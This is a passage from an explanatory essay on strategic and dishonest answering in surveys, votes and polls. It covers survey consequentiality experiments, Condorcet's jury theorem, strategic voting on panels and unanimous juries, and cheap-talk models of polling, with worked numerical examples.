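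In the first version, the die leaves only one project in play, so a vote against one row of trees can't help another. The chance of planting rises with every yes, so participants don't have to wonder whether the vote will be close. With about 29 people in a session, one extra yes raised the chosen project's chances by roughly three percentage points. The bag of chips gives the same probabilities but makes it harder to see that the projects don't compete.

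Willingness to pay did not differ significantly across the three versions with real payments, even though participants in the third had to guess the rule. But their answers were noisier. The unexplained variation in values was about 50% larger with the secret rule than with the die, and about 70% larger with the bag of chips. When Vossler and colleagues asked whether participants had considered how others might vote, 13 of the 52 people with the secret rule said this had affected at least one of their answers, compared with one of the 55 people in the version without payments.

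In that fourth version, participants were willing to pay an average of C$59.63 for a typical project, compared with C$45.05 in the version with the die. This 32% gap is much smaller than the doubling in the recycling experiment. The researchers had also deliberately left vague how anyone would pay for a future policy, so the condition about compulsory payment may not have been met.

After the vote, participants rated how strongly they thought public authorities would take their choices into account, from "not at all" to "very strongly". In the fourth version, 30 people chose "moderately" or higher. When Vossler and colleagues dropped the other 25, the difference between these hypothetical values and the real ones was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that whether respondents think a survey matters is far more important than whether their choices are real or hypothetical.

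The result is suggestive, but dropping almost half of a small group also makes a real difference harder to detect. The cutoff also fits the theory poorly, since under the theory any influence above zero should be enough. Only one of the 55 people answered "not at all". Most of those the researchers dropped thought they had a weak influence, so they should have answered honestly too.

### Do respondents believe that the survey matters?

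A more general objection is that in most field surveys that use such ratings, respondents' beliefs are not randomly assigned. A resident who distrusts the council may for that reason both doubt that it will read the survey and oppose the bridge. Another may want the bridge so much that they persuade themselves that the council will listen. If analysts compare believers with doubters, or drop the doubters, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from incentives or from other differences between the two groups. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, raise this problem and add that no one can objectively measure these beliefs.

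The wording of the question makes this worse. A respondent can believe that the authorities will take the survey seriously without believing that they will ever send a bill. Such a respondent has good reason to say yes too often, but researchers who ask only about influence would count them as an ideal respondent, so beliefs about influence and payment need separate questions.

Defenders of the framework can point out that the ticket-stub and recycling experiments don't have this problem, because the researchers controlled whether votes counted. This is the best reply, and I think the experiments do show that consequences change answers.

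It doesn't show that a sentence in a cover letter can create the same belief as a die on the table, and Zawojska and Krawczyk note that such statements sometimes don't convince people.

Vossler and colleagues reply with a statistical test of whether participants' ratings of influence were related to unmeasured differences in taste for the trees. They found no evidence of a relationship, but only 55 people took part in the relevant version, so the test could have missed a sizeable one.

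Carson and Groves rely more on common sense. They find it implausible that anyone would pay for a survey while clearly intending to ignore it, so most respondents should assume that it has some influence. The evidence partly supports them. Poe and Vossler report that in a survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, fewer than 7% of respondents thought the results would have no effect. If any perceived influence above zero is enough for truthful answers, then few people need convincing, and it matters less that the ratings are crude. In the Quebec results, however, the amount of influence needed is higher.

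A better field test would randomly vary what respondents are told about how officials will use the survey, then compare everyone in each group, including those who don't believe what they are told. This would measure the effect of the information without sorting people by their beliefs. Some recent surveys still only record beliefs. Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat surveyed 927 French residents for *Policy Consequentiality in Tourism Discrete Choice Experiments* (2026) and found that people with stronger beliefs in the survey's influence engaged more with the questions, were less likely to opt out, were more sensitive to cost, and stated lower values overall. This could be because believers take the price seriously, or because careful people are more inclined to believe that surveys have influence.

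Zawojska and Krawczyk tried to reward truthful answers to a hypothetical question, so that respondents would not need to believe the survey could affect policy. They asked 195 Warsaw residents for the most they would pay each year, in extra tax, for solar panels in the city's public spaces. Respondents had already decided how to split 1,000 złoty (about €220) between themselves and a tree-planting charity. In one randomly assigned version, the researchers explained that for three people they would replace the person's own split with the average split of respondents who had given similar answers about solar panels. Someone who overstated what they would pay for the panels would be grouped with greener respondents, and might end up giving the charity more than they wanted to.

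The average stated value was 300 złoty in this version and 198 in the ordinary one. So the incentive for honesty raised stated values, whereas real payments usually lower them. Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that this makes sense for an open-ended question, because respondents have a reason to name a low figure if they fear that the city will base their tax on it.

The experiment shows that explaining an incentive can change answers by half, but it does not show that the higher figures were more truthful. The incentive works only if respondents expect people who value solar panels to be generous to trees as well. The correlation between the two in the incentivised version was only 0.19, and only about half of a separate group of 166 people predicted a positive relationship. Respondents also found the incentivised rules harder to follow. In that version, 58% said they had definitely understood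 the instructions, compared with 81% in the ordinary version.

Zawojska and Krawczyk also mention a newer worry, from work by Comerford and Lades, that respondents can take a survey's consequences too seriously. A resident who believes their answer may impose a $100 tax on the whole town might consider whether it is right to make the neighbours pay for the footbridge, instead of what it is worth to their own household.

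## Respondents who want the right answer but vote against their own evidence

The commuter lied to get a shorter journey, and some residents had reason to overstate their support for a bridge they hoped others would pay for. People can also answer falsely without such a motive. Suppose everyone on the panel wants to accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and nobody gains anything else from the decision. A panellist who thinks the proposal is probably bad may still have good reason to vote for it.

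### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to voters who judge independently and are each right more often than not. If each voter is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time in a group of three, 85% in a group of 11, and 99.9% in a group of 101.

Members of the example panel are also right 65% of the time, but their errors aren't independent. A more general version of the theorem covers this case. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) states it for a jury in which each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability P_G and an innocent one with probability P_I. If conviction requires a fraction q of the votes, a large jury will almost always be right when

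P_G > q > P_I.

For the panel, the corresponding probabilities of a yes are 40% and 10%, and majority rule's cut-off of 50% lies outside that range.

Both versions assume that people vote on their own evidence and ignore what others might know. *Commitee decisions* describes this as an unstated hypothesis in Condorcet's analysis that looks harmless because the jurors share the same goal. But Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that even a voter who wants the group to be right may do better by voting against their own evidence when everyone else votes on theirs.

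### What a split vote reveals

A panel of three decides by majority whether to accept a proposal. One panellist, who isn't impressed, puts the chance that the proposal is good at 40% and would reject it if deciding alone. But that panellist's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree with each other.

Suppose the other two vote honestly. They split when exactly one of them is impressed, which happens with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for a good proposal and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a bad one. A split is therefore evidence that the proposal is good, since it means that somebody was impressed, and bad proposals rarely impress anyone. Combining this with the panellist's own lack of enthusiasm, the chance that the proposal is good, given a split, is

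(0.6 × 0.48) / (0.6 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.18) = 0.64.

So the panellist should vote yes, even if they think the other two are unlikely to have split. If the other two agree, the third vote changes nothing, so the panellist may as well vote as if the other two had split.

An impressed panellist should also vote yes, so the best reply to two honest colleagues is to vote yes every time. The proposal then passes if either colleague is impressed, and the panel's accuracy rises from 66% to 72.5%. Neither colleague has a reason to stop voting honestly, so this is an equilibrium.

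This strategy works only if the panel settles which member will always vote yes. If all three reason the same way and always vote yes, they accept everything and are right half the time.

The underlying problem is that the cut-off is too high. If a single yes were enough to accept a proposal, honest voting would be an equilibrium and the panel would be right 76% of the time. More generally, when people have equally good evidence and the same goal, honest voting is an equilibrium only if the cut-off is the one that makes the best use of honest votes. A vote is pivotal if it takes the count up to the cut-off. If a panellist with the pivotal vote would rather go against their own evidence, the cut-off is in the wrong place.

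### How often to vote yes

If the panellists can't agree on different roles, they can all use the same strategy and leave part of it to chance. Suppose impressed panellists always vote yes, and unimpressed ones vote yes with probability r. A panellist then votes yes with probability 0.4 + 0.6r on a good proposal and 0.1 + 0.9r on a bad one.

Unimpressed panellists are willing to randomise only if yes and no are equally good for them. That requires a good and a bad proposal to be equally likely, given that they are unimpressed and the other two have split:

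0.6 × (0.4 + 0.6r) × 0.6(1 − r) = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9r) × 0.9(1 − r)

The left side covers a good proposal and the right side a bad one. Each multiplies the chance that the panellist is unimpressed by the chances that one colleague votes yes and the other votes no. (Either colleague could be the one who votes yes, but that doubles both sides and cancels.) Dividing both sides by 1 − r leaves

0.144 + 0.216r = 0.081 + 0.729r,

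so r is 0.063 / 0.513, or about 12%. The same method works for larger panels:

| Panel size | Unimpressed panellists who vote yes | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals rejected | Correct overall | Correct overall with honest votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 46% | 89% | 67% | 66% |
| 11 | 27% | 67% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| 101 | 33% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 51% |

Strategic voting hardly improves the accuracy of a panel of three, but it takes a panel of 101 from no better than a coin flip to nearly always right. The false yes votes raise the expected share of yes votes to about 60% for a good proposal and 39% for a bad one, so the 50% cut-off falls between them.

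The organiser gets a reliable decision but a misleading count. With 101 panellists, about 20% of the panel vote yes against their own evidence when the proposal is good, and about 29% do so when it is bad. Someone who takes a 60% yes vote to mean that 60% of the panel were impressed is wrong by a third.

To reach this equilibrium, panellists also have to know how often good and bad proposals impress people, and expect everyone else to work out the same r. There are bad equilibria too, such as all 101 voting no whatever they think.

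### Juries that must be unanimous

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that strategic voting undermines the protection that requiring a unanimous vote to convict is meant to give innocent defendants. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* illustrates the argument with three jurors who each see one piece of evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the jurors want to convict only if they are at least 70% sure of guilt.

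When a three-person jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote can change the verdict only if the other two vote to convict. If those two are voting honestly and the juror's own evidence points to innocence, two of the three pieces of evidence point to guilt. That makes guilt 80% likely, so the juror should vote to convict. Under majority rule, the juror's vote matters only when the other two disagree. Their evidence then cancels out and the juror's own evidence is the best guide, so honest voting is an equilibrium.

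The effect can be large. Consider a jury of 12 whose members have evidence of equal quality and want to be 90% sure of guilt before convicting. If they all voted honestly under a unanimity rule, they would convict about one in 244 million innocent defendants, but only 7% of guilty ones. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict 58% of the time, and the jury convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and 35% of guilty ones.

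If seven of 12 votes are enough to convict, honest voting is an equilibrium, and the jury convicts 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquits 2% of guilty ones. Requiring unanimity raises both error rates. As a unanimous jury grows beyond 12, its rate of false convictions rises towards 0.8%.

At the opposite extreme, where a single vote is enough to convict, this jury never convicts anyone. When nobody else is voting to convict, a juror whose evidence points to guilt knows that their own vote will decide the case. But they are only 80% sure and want to be 90% sure before convicting, so they vote to acquit too.

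A good reply to this criticism of unanimous juries is that jurors talk before they vote, and that in many courts a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) gives conditions under which either feature makes honest voting an equilibrium, and shows that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. With mistrials, a juror can be pivotal when all the others vote to convict or when all the others vote to acquit, so being pivotal is no longer clear evidence of guilt.

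*Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* accepts that mistrials can restore honest voting but argues that they waste evidence. If repeated trials use an average of, say, 30 jurors before a jury agrees, a single jury of 30 deciding by majority would be less likely to convict the innocent or to acquit the guilty.

Neither feature helps much with a survey. Respondents usually answer alone, and an organiser who announces that a two-thirds yes vote will trigger an action normally treats anything less as a no. Letting people see earlier answers doesn't necessarily help either. When voters are in similar positions, a late voter can still reason as if their own vote were pivotal, and that assumption already accounts for any information in the earlier votes.

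Some respondents with poor evidence who want the group to be right may prefer not to answer, because leaving the decision to people who know more can produce a better result. An organiser who chases up every missing response may therefore be collecting uninformative answers.

### Large electorates

Real voters also differ in how much evidence they would need to support a proposal or a candidate. In *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) studied large two-candidate elections whose voters differ in this way. They found that the share of voters whose vote depends on their own evidence shrinks to zero as the electorate grows, but the election still chooses the candidate who would win if all the voters shared what they know.

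These findings are compatible because a tiny share of a large electorate is still a lot of people. Suppose that 990,000 of a million voters ignore their evidence and split evenly. The other 10,000 follow their evidence, which favours the better candidate 60% of the time. The better candidate leads among them by about 2,000 votes, and that lead typically varies by only 100 or so by chance.

In the theory, the vote splits evenly because voters decide what they should do if the result is close, and their answers push the expected result towards the cut-off. A candidate who needs 60% to win gets very close to 60% in equilibrium. An organiser who raised the threshold from 50% to 60% could therefore see support rise by ten points without anyone's opinion changing. The size of a majority in such a vote is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

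The result generally fails if voters are uncertain about how preferences are distributed among them. A close vote could then mean that the evidence is evenly balanced, or that more people than expected dislike the candidate for other reasons. This is a serious limitation for surveys, because respondents seldom know much about one another's preferences.

### When groups can coordinate

Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, studied votes in which groups can change their answers together. Their model includes *contingent voters*, whose preferred action depends on the facts, and *committed voters*, who prefer the same action whatever the facts. The researchers judge a vote by whether it produces the *informed majority choice*, the action most voters would want if they all knew the facts. They assume that neither side has enough committed voters to decide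 the vote alone. Groups can agree on a plan before seeing any evidence but can't discuss the evidence afterwards.

In one example with three voters, one always wants to accept a proposal, one always wants to reject it, and the third wants to accept it only if it is good. If the first two vote for what they want, their votes cancel out and the third voter decides the outcome. No voter can then do better by changing only their own vote.

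Suppose that good and bad proposals are equally likely and each voter's evidence is right 80% of the time. If all three vote according to their evidence, the group accepts good proposals 90% of the time instead of 80%. The contingent voter gains, and the committed voters lose nothing because they care only about how often the group accepts a proposal, which is still half the time. So the original votes are an equilibrium but not a strong equilibrium.

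Han and colleagues prove that every strong equilibrium produces the informed majority choice with a probability that approaches 100% as the electorate grows. They also prove that an approximate strong equilibrium always exists, in which the amount a group of voters could gain by changing its votes shrinks to zero as the electorate grows.

Honest voting can be an approximate equilibrium without being an exact one. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) gives the example of landlords voting on a housing tax that they want only if it will raise rents. If it will, 90% of them receive evidence that it will, and if it won't, 40% still do. When a large group votes honestly, the result is almost always right. But a landlord's vote changes the result only when the others split evenly, which is much more likely if the tax won't raise rents, so a landlord who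 reasons strategically should always vote no. Doing so gains the landlord almost nothing, because the others almost never split evenly.

In the panel example, honest voting needs only a rough correction. If a share r of unimpressed panellists vote yes, a very large panel gets good proposals right when 0.4 + 0.6r is above 0.5, and bad ones right when 0.1 + 0.9r is below 0.5. Any r between about 17% and 44% satisfies both conditions, so the panellists don't all have to work out the same figure.

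Committed voters shift this range. Suppose 10% of the panel always vote yes, 30% always vote no, and 60% are contingent. Most people still want to accept good proposals and reject bad ones, but the contingent voters now have to make up for the extra noes. For the vote to do both, between 44% and 63% of the contingent voters who aren't impressed have to vote yes.

Han and colleagues contrast this with two kinds of non-strategic voting. *Informative* voters follow their own evidence, and *sincere* voters choose as if the decision were theirs alone. Both kinds vote the same way in the panel example, but they can differ. If 80% of proposals were good, an unimpressed panellist would still think the proposal was probably good, and so would vote yes if sincere but no if informative. In large groups, informative voting works only if the cut-off lies between the share of favourable evidence for a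 good proposal and the share for a bad one. Sincere voting works only if it is also an equilibrium.

They conclude that strategic voting outperforms honest voting. This is true of their model, but the model gives voters a lot of help. They know how reliable the evidence is and how many voters of each type there are, and groups of any size can agree on a plan. The theorem describes what a stable arrangement would achieve and leaves open how a thousand people filling in a form would find one. (A mechanism that also asks respondents to predict the others' answers, covered in a later section, lets contingent voters report their evidence honestly.)

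### When the facts divide people

The contingent voters in that model all want the same thing once they know the facts. Deng and colleagues studied contingent voters who want opposite things. A community is voting on a housing tax, and nobody knows whether it will raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it will raise rents, and tenants want it if it will lower them. If everyone knew the effect, a simple majority vote would give the larger group what it wanted, so while the effect is uncertain, the smaller group has a reason to stop the larger one from finding out.

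Suppose, in a version of the panel example, that most of a very large panel want to accept good proposals and reject bad ones, but a minority want the reverse, perhaps because they work for a competitor. The majority use the earlier strategy, in which a third of those who aren't impressed vote yes. Then 60% of the majority vote yes if the proposal is good, and 40% do if it is bad.

If the majority make up 90% of the panel, their yes votes equal 54% of the whole panel for a good proposal and 36% for a bad one. The other 10% can't change either result, because a good proposal still gets 54% if they all vote no, and a bad one gets only 46% if they all vote yes.

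If the majority make up 80%, the figures are 48% and 32%. The minority can then block good proposals by all voting no, or pass bad ones by all voting yes, without knowing which kind they face. If they all vote no, the majority can respond by voting yes more often, but the minority can then switch to voting yes and pass the bad proposals. Each side always has a reason to change, so no strong equilibrium exists.

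The threshold for this panel is five-sixths, and Deng and colleagues prove that majority voting has such a threshold in general. Strong equilibria exist only above the threshold, and all of them lead to the informed majority choice. They also design a rule whose threshold is never higher than majority voting's and is sometimes lower, and show that, under mild assumptions, no other rule can do better. When two opposed groups are close in size, no rule reliably gives the larger group what it would want if it knew the facts.

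This pessimistic result depends on large groups acting together. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) propose a weaker requirement, that no group of at most k people can gain by changing their strategies together. This is an ordinary equilibrium when k is 1 and a strong one when k is the whole electorate. They work out the largest k for which the requirement holds mainly for schemes that pay respondents, but they also suggest applying the idea to voting, since the groups that can upset a voting equilibrium are usually large.

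If the minority in the 80–20 panel start out evenly divided between yes and no, a good proposal gets 58% of the vote. To block it, opponents making up at least 8% of the panel would have to switch their votes together. In a panel of 1,000, that is 80 people, which a trade union or a well-organised online group might be able to coordinate.

### Do people reason this way?

Under a rule that requires a unanimous vote to convict, the reasoning is fairly simple, since a person's vote matters only if everyone else votes guilty. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) asked participants in groups of three or six to vote on which of two jars a set of coloured balls had come from. One jar represented guilt and the other innocence. Each participant saw one ball, whose colour indicated the correct jar 70% of the time.

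When the groups had to be unanimous to convict and couldn't talk first, theory predicted that participants with "innocent" evidence would vote guilty 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. They actually voted against their evidence about 36% and 48% of the time, so the rate was higher in the larger groups, as predicted. Since nobody had any reason to prefer one jar to the other, self-interest can't explain these votes.

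But the shortfall in the larger groups changes the verdicts. At the predicted rates, a group of three would wrongly convict about 14% of the time and a group of six about 19%. If everyone with "guilty" evidence votes guilty, the observed rates give about 17% and 7%. The individual votes broadly support the theory, but not its prediction that larger unanimous juries can convict more innocent people.

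Riley accepts that the experiment roughly supports the strategic model but calls choosing between jars a "bland decision". He expects people making a committee decision that involves office politics to stick to their opinions however others might report. A manager who thinks a proposal is bad wants it rejected, and won't be moved by the thought that a split panel would be evidence in its favour. Riley also cites research showing that people give others' information less weight than their own.

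If Riley is right, the large panel votes honestly and majority rule rejects nearly every good proposal. An organiser might lower the cut-off to 25% to compensate. But if the strategic model is right, the panellists largely correct the problem themselves, and the lower cut-off could lead the organiser to accept every proposal.

Riley offers no data from charged decisions, and he thinks real behaviour lies somewhere between the two models. He also finds it very plausible that a juror would change their mind on learning that all the others agreed. Still, the experiment gives his side some support, because around half or more of the participants with "innocent" evidence voted in line with it, even with a bland question and simple odds. The budget experiment by Puppe and Rollmann also suggests that people often miss profitable strategies that take some working out.

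Majority rule could still work on a very large panel if 80% of members always voted according to their opinions, because only a little over a sixth of the unimpressed members need to vote yes. But the other 20% would have to know whether to vote yes when unimpressed or no when impressed. On a panel that is easier to impress, where good proposals impress 90% of members and bad ones 60%, a split between two honest colleagues is evidence that the proposal is bad. An impressed panellist whose colleagues split should therefore vote no, because the chance that the proposal is good is only 36%.

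## Polls that inform a policymaker who is free to interpret them

Most polls come with no decision rule. Officials commission a survey, read the results and do what they think best. Politicians value such polls highly. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) quotes figures that attribute 46% of spending on US congressional campaigns in 1990 and 1992 to political consultants, mainly pollsters. Respondents to these polls can affect the decision only by changing what the policymaker believes, and a policymaker who suspects them of trying to do so can discount their answers.

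Economists call this kind of communication *cheap talk*, because a message has no direct consequences for the sender, can't be checked and commits nobody to anything. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the founding model. An expert knows a figure and sends a message to a decision maker, who then picks a policy on a scale. Both want a higher policy when the true figure is higher, but the expert always wants a somewhat higher one than the decision maker. Suppose a surveyor knows what share of the rooms in the old building are faulty, and the employer thinks every share is equally likely. The employer wants to set repair spending, as a percentage of the maximum, equal to that share, and the surveyor wants it five percentage points higher. The employer can't believe an exact figure, because the surveyor would inflate it. At best, the surveyor can credibly report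 whether the share is below 13%, between 13% and 47%, or above 47%. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the employer ignores the surveyor, so the surveyor has no reason to say anything meaningful.

### Why honesty survives only in small polls

Now replace the surveyor with staff who each know about one room. The following is a simplified illustration, based on a model in which Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013), in *Strategic information transmission networks*, extend Crawford and Sobel's set-up to many people. The employer asks n staff, "Is your room faulty?" and will spend $1 million multiplied by its estimate of the share of faulty rooms. If k of them honestly say yes, the best estimate is

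(k + 1) / (n + 2).

With n respondents, each additional yes raises the estimate by 1/(n + 2). For example, with eight respondents, three yes answers lead to a budget of $400,000 and four lead to $500,000.

One employee has a sound room but wants the employer to spend more than the evidence supports, by a fraction b of the $1 million. The employee's loss is the square of the distance between the actual budget and this ideal. If everyone else is honest, an honest no leaves the budget too low by b on average. A false yes raises it by 1/(n + 2), which may overshoot. Honesty is at least as good as lying if the overshoot is at least as large as the original shortfall, which means

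b ≤ 1 / (2(n + 2)).

For an employee who wants an extra $50,000, b is 0.05, and the poll can have at most eight respondents if answers are to stay truthful. With eight, a false yes turns a $50,000 shortfall into a $50,000 excess, so the employee gains nothing. With nine, it adds about $91,000 and leaves an excess of only $41,000, so the employee does better by lying.

| Respondents | Effect of one answer on the budget | Largest bias that allows honesty | Typical error if all are honest |
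|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $333,000 | $167,000 | $236,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $183,000 |
| 8 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $129,000 |
| 18 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $91,000 |
| 101 | $9,700 | $4,900 | $40,000 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

Every answer here moves the budget a little, whereas in a binding majority vote an answer usually has no effect and occasionally decides the outcome. The temptation to lie is greatest with 18 respondents, when a false yes adds exactly the $50,000 that the employee wants. It shrinks as the number of respondents grows beyond that, and in a poll of 10,000 a false yes adds only about $100. The model leaves out any dislike of lying, so it predicts a lie even in the larger poll, but an employee who dislikes lying even slightly would probably tell the truth there.

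If lying carries no penalty and all 101 staff want an extra $50,000, the employer can't believe them all. In any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, at most eight answer honestly and the employer ignores the rest. The typical error is then $129,000, compared with $40,000 if all 101 were honest. The larger error also hurts the staff, who care about getting the budget roughly right as well as about the extra $50,000. Galeotti and colleagues show that everyone in the model, whatever their bias, prefers the same equilibria. The staff would all gain if they could bind themselves to answer honestly, but they have no way to do so.

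Respondents who would lie to one policymaker can have reason to answer honestly when a second also reads the poll. Suppose a facilities manager and a safety officer both read the poll and control separate repair budgets. An employee wants the manager to spend $200,000 more, and the officer $200,000 less, than each would choose. A false yes would raise both budgets, which the employee would like in the manager's case but dislike slightly more in the officer's. The employee therefore does best to answer honestly, however many people take part. This works only for respondents whose views lie near the middle of the policymakers' views.

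### Centrists and extremists

Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, studied a population with many different political views. Each person has a private signal about the facts, while the policymaker has none and holds the median view. The policymaker polls a sample, whose members each send one of two messages, and then chooses a policy on a scale. Honest answers from everyone are an equilibrium only if the sample is small and people's views are fairly similar. Above some finite sample size, they are no longer an equilibrium.

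Larger polls have two kinds of respondents. *Centrists*, whose views are close to the policymaker's, report their signals honestly. *Extremists* give whichever answer pushes policy their way, whatever their signal. As the poll grows, each answer has less effect, so only people whose views are even closer to the policymaker's remain honest. The share of centrists falls towards zero, but their number keeps growing, and in the limit the policymaker learns the truth.

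The building example gives a rough idea of how the number of honest answers grows with the size of the poll. Suppose employees' ideal budgets range evenly from $250,000 below the employer's to $250,000 above it, and the employer knows each person's leaning. In a poll of 1,000, about 44 people answer honestly, all with ideal budgets within about $11,000 of the employer's. In a poll of 100,000, about 446 do. The employer has to ask a hundred times as many people to get ten times as many honest answers, and still learns less from those 100,000 than from 1,000 people who all told the truth.

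Even this slow improvement happens only if enough people think like the policymaker. Morgan and Stocken find that an ideologically isolated policymaker can't learn everything from a poll, however large. For example, an employer whose staff all want at least $50,000 more than it does faces the limit of eight honest answers no matter how many people it asks.

### Correcting the count

A pollster who treats every answer as honest gets both the estimate and its margin of error wrong. Morgan and Stocken construct estimators that allow for strategic answers. The idea is easiest to see when the pollster knows how many respondents are of each kind. Suppose that in a poll of 1,000, 50% always say yes, 30% always say no and 20% are honest, and that 56% of all the answers are yes. The usual reading is that 56% of rooms are faulty, give or take three points. But people who would have said yes anyway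 supply 50 of those 56 points. The other six come from the honest 20%, so the corrected estimate is

(56% − 50%) / 20% = 30%.

Dividing by 20% also multiplies the sampling error by five, so the margin is about 15 points either way. If the pollster knew which respondents were honest and used only those 200 answers, the margin would be about six points.

The correction also depends heavily on the assumed shares. If 45% always say yes and 25% are honest, the same 56% implies that 44% of rooms are faulty. The pollster can't tell from the count which assumption is right, and has to get the shares from somewhere else, such as data on respondents' political views and a theory of who will answer honestly. If the theory is wrong and everyone told the truth, the 56% was accurate and the correction wrongly lowers it to 30%.

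### Polls that candidates and voters read

Polls also guide candidates, who can change their positions before an election. Meirowitz (2005), in *Polling games and information revelation in the Downsian framework*, models two candidates who care only about winning and choose positions on a single line. Both see the poll and move to their best estimate of the median voter's ideal position. A respondent is therefore in much the same situation as someone informing a single policymaker, and in most versions of the model honest answers can't be an equilibrium.

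Respondents still have a reason to exaggerate even if the candidates see only the median of the reported positions. The median discourages exaggeration when it is itself the decision, but here the candidates combine it with what they already believe. Suppose they expect the median voter to be at 5 on a ten-point scale and move only halfway towards the median of a small poll. A respondent at 7 who expects to be the middle respondent should report 9, because that brings the candidates to 7.

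A cruder question gets more informative answers. Meirowitz finds equilibria in which answers are partly informative when the poll asks only which party people prefer. Some respondents still name a party they won't vote for, to pull the candidates' positions towards their own. Similar equilibria exist when the poll asks for a position and the candidates see the average, but in these every respondent claims to be at one end of the scale or the other, so the public would look completely polarised to anyone who took the answers literally.

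Respondents may also want to influence other voters. Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a Poll?*, study a pre-election poll when voting takes some effort. If supporters of the trailing side think the race is close enough for their votes to matter, they have more reason to turn out, while supporters of the leader may stay at home. Each respondent therefore wants their own side to appear behind, and can make this more likely by claiming to support the opponent. Burke and Taylor find that honest answers can be an equilibrium if the electorate is small and voting takes almost no effort, but not if the electorate is large or voting takes considerable effort. When an honest equilibrium exists, the poll can make people better off by sparing the minority a pointless trip to vote.

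Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, explains this narrow exception for three voters. When two agree and voting is only a small burden, knowing that they agree helps them win, and that benefit outweighs the gains from misleading people in other cases. In Luxen's own model of a large election, a poll carries no information if all its respondents are strategic. It becomes informative if more than half of them always tell the truth, although the rest still have reason to lie. In either case, the majority's candidate almost certainly wins, and the lies can at most affect the margin of victory.

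### Do respondents behave this way?

Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, ran laboratory elections in which they assigned each participant a colour, red or blue. Participants in groups of nine earned $2 if their colour won and paid 25 or 50 cents to vote. In seven of the groups, participants first told a poll whether they would vote and for which colour, and saw the totals before deciding. The researchers calculated that no equilibrium included honest answers. Yet very few participants misreported the colour they would vote for. They were much less reliable about turnout, since 82% said they would vote and at most 50% did.

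This counts against the theory, but perhaps less than it seems to. The reason to lie depends on supporters turning out more when their side is behind, and in this experiment they turned out less. Participants voted 60% of the time when the poll showed a close race, 49% when it showed their colour well ahead and 29% when it showed their colour well behind. Making a close race look like a defeat would therefore have discouraged the liar's own side more than the other. Participants may have been honest out of habit or because they sensed that lying wouldn't work, and the experiment doesn't show which.

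People give false answers to real polls, but often for reasons that have nothing to do with policy. Luxen cites research on the "Bradley effect", in which people tell pollsters that they will vote for a Black candidate and then don't. A respondent who wants to make a good impression on the interviewer would do this even if nobody used the results. Respondents to many political polls also have little idea who will read their answers. President Kennedy, for example, kept his polling figures in a safe at his brother's house.

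The best evidence for strategic answers when someone else makes the decision is still the experiment with business grants in India, but its groups all had about five people, so it couldn't show whether honesty declines as a poll grows. A direct test would give respondents a known bias, let a free policymaker respond to their answers, and randomly vary how many people take part. The prediction is that the same person with the same evidence answers honestly in a group of five and falsely in a group of 50. Neither of these experiments tested this prediction, so it would be premature to apply a correction like the one above to real polls.

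### What a binding rule gains and gives up

When the policymaker and the respondents want the same thing, they do better without a binding majority rule. In the example with 101 panellists, an organiser who wants only to accept good proposals and reject bad ones can infer that a proposal is probably good if it impresses at least 23 panellists. Panellists who share that goal do best to answer honestly, and the organiser then decides correctly more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for majority rule in the strategic equilibrium.

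Things change when the organiser has a different goal. Suppose the organiser earns a fee on accepted proposals and will accept anything with at least a 10% chance of being good, while the panellists want to accept only proposals that are more likely good than bad. Heese (2026), in *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making*, sets out reasoning that applies here and is easiest to follow in odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

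- A panellist's answer matters only if a no would make the organiser reject the proposal.
- A no reduces the odds that the proposal is good by a third at most, since 60% of panellists are unimpressed by a good proposal and 90% by a bad one.
- So the other answers must already have brought the odds below 1 to 6.
- An impressed panellist's own evidence multiplies the odds by four, which still leaves them below 4 to 6, or a 40% chance.

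Even an impressed panellist therefore wants the organiser to reject the proposal whenever their answer would change the decision, so they say no. Unimpressed panellists also say no. The organiser learns nothing from 101 noes and accepts every proposal, good or bad.

If the organiser is bound by majority rule, the fee no longer affects how panellists interpret a close vote, so they can return to the strategic equilibrium, in which the panel is nearly always right. The organiser also gains. An organiser who will accept a proposal with a 10% chance of being good values a good proposal nine times as much as it dislikes a bad one, but avoiding nearly all the bad ones still outweighs losing 3% of the good ones.

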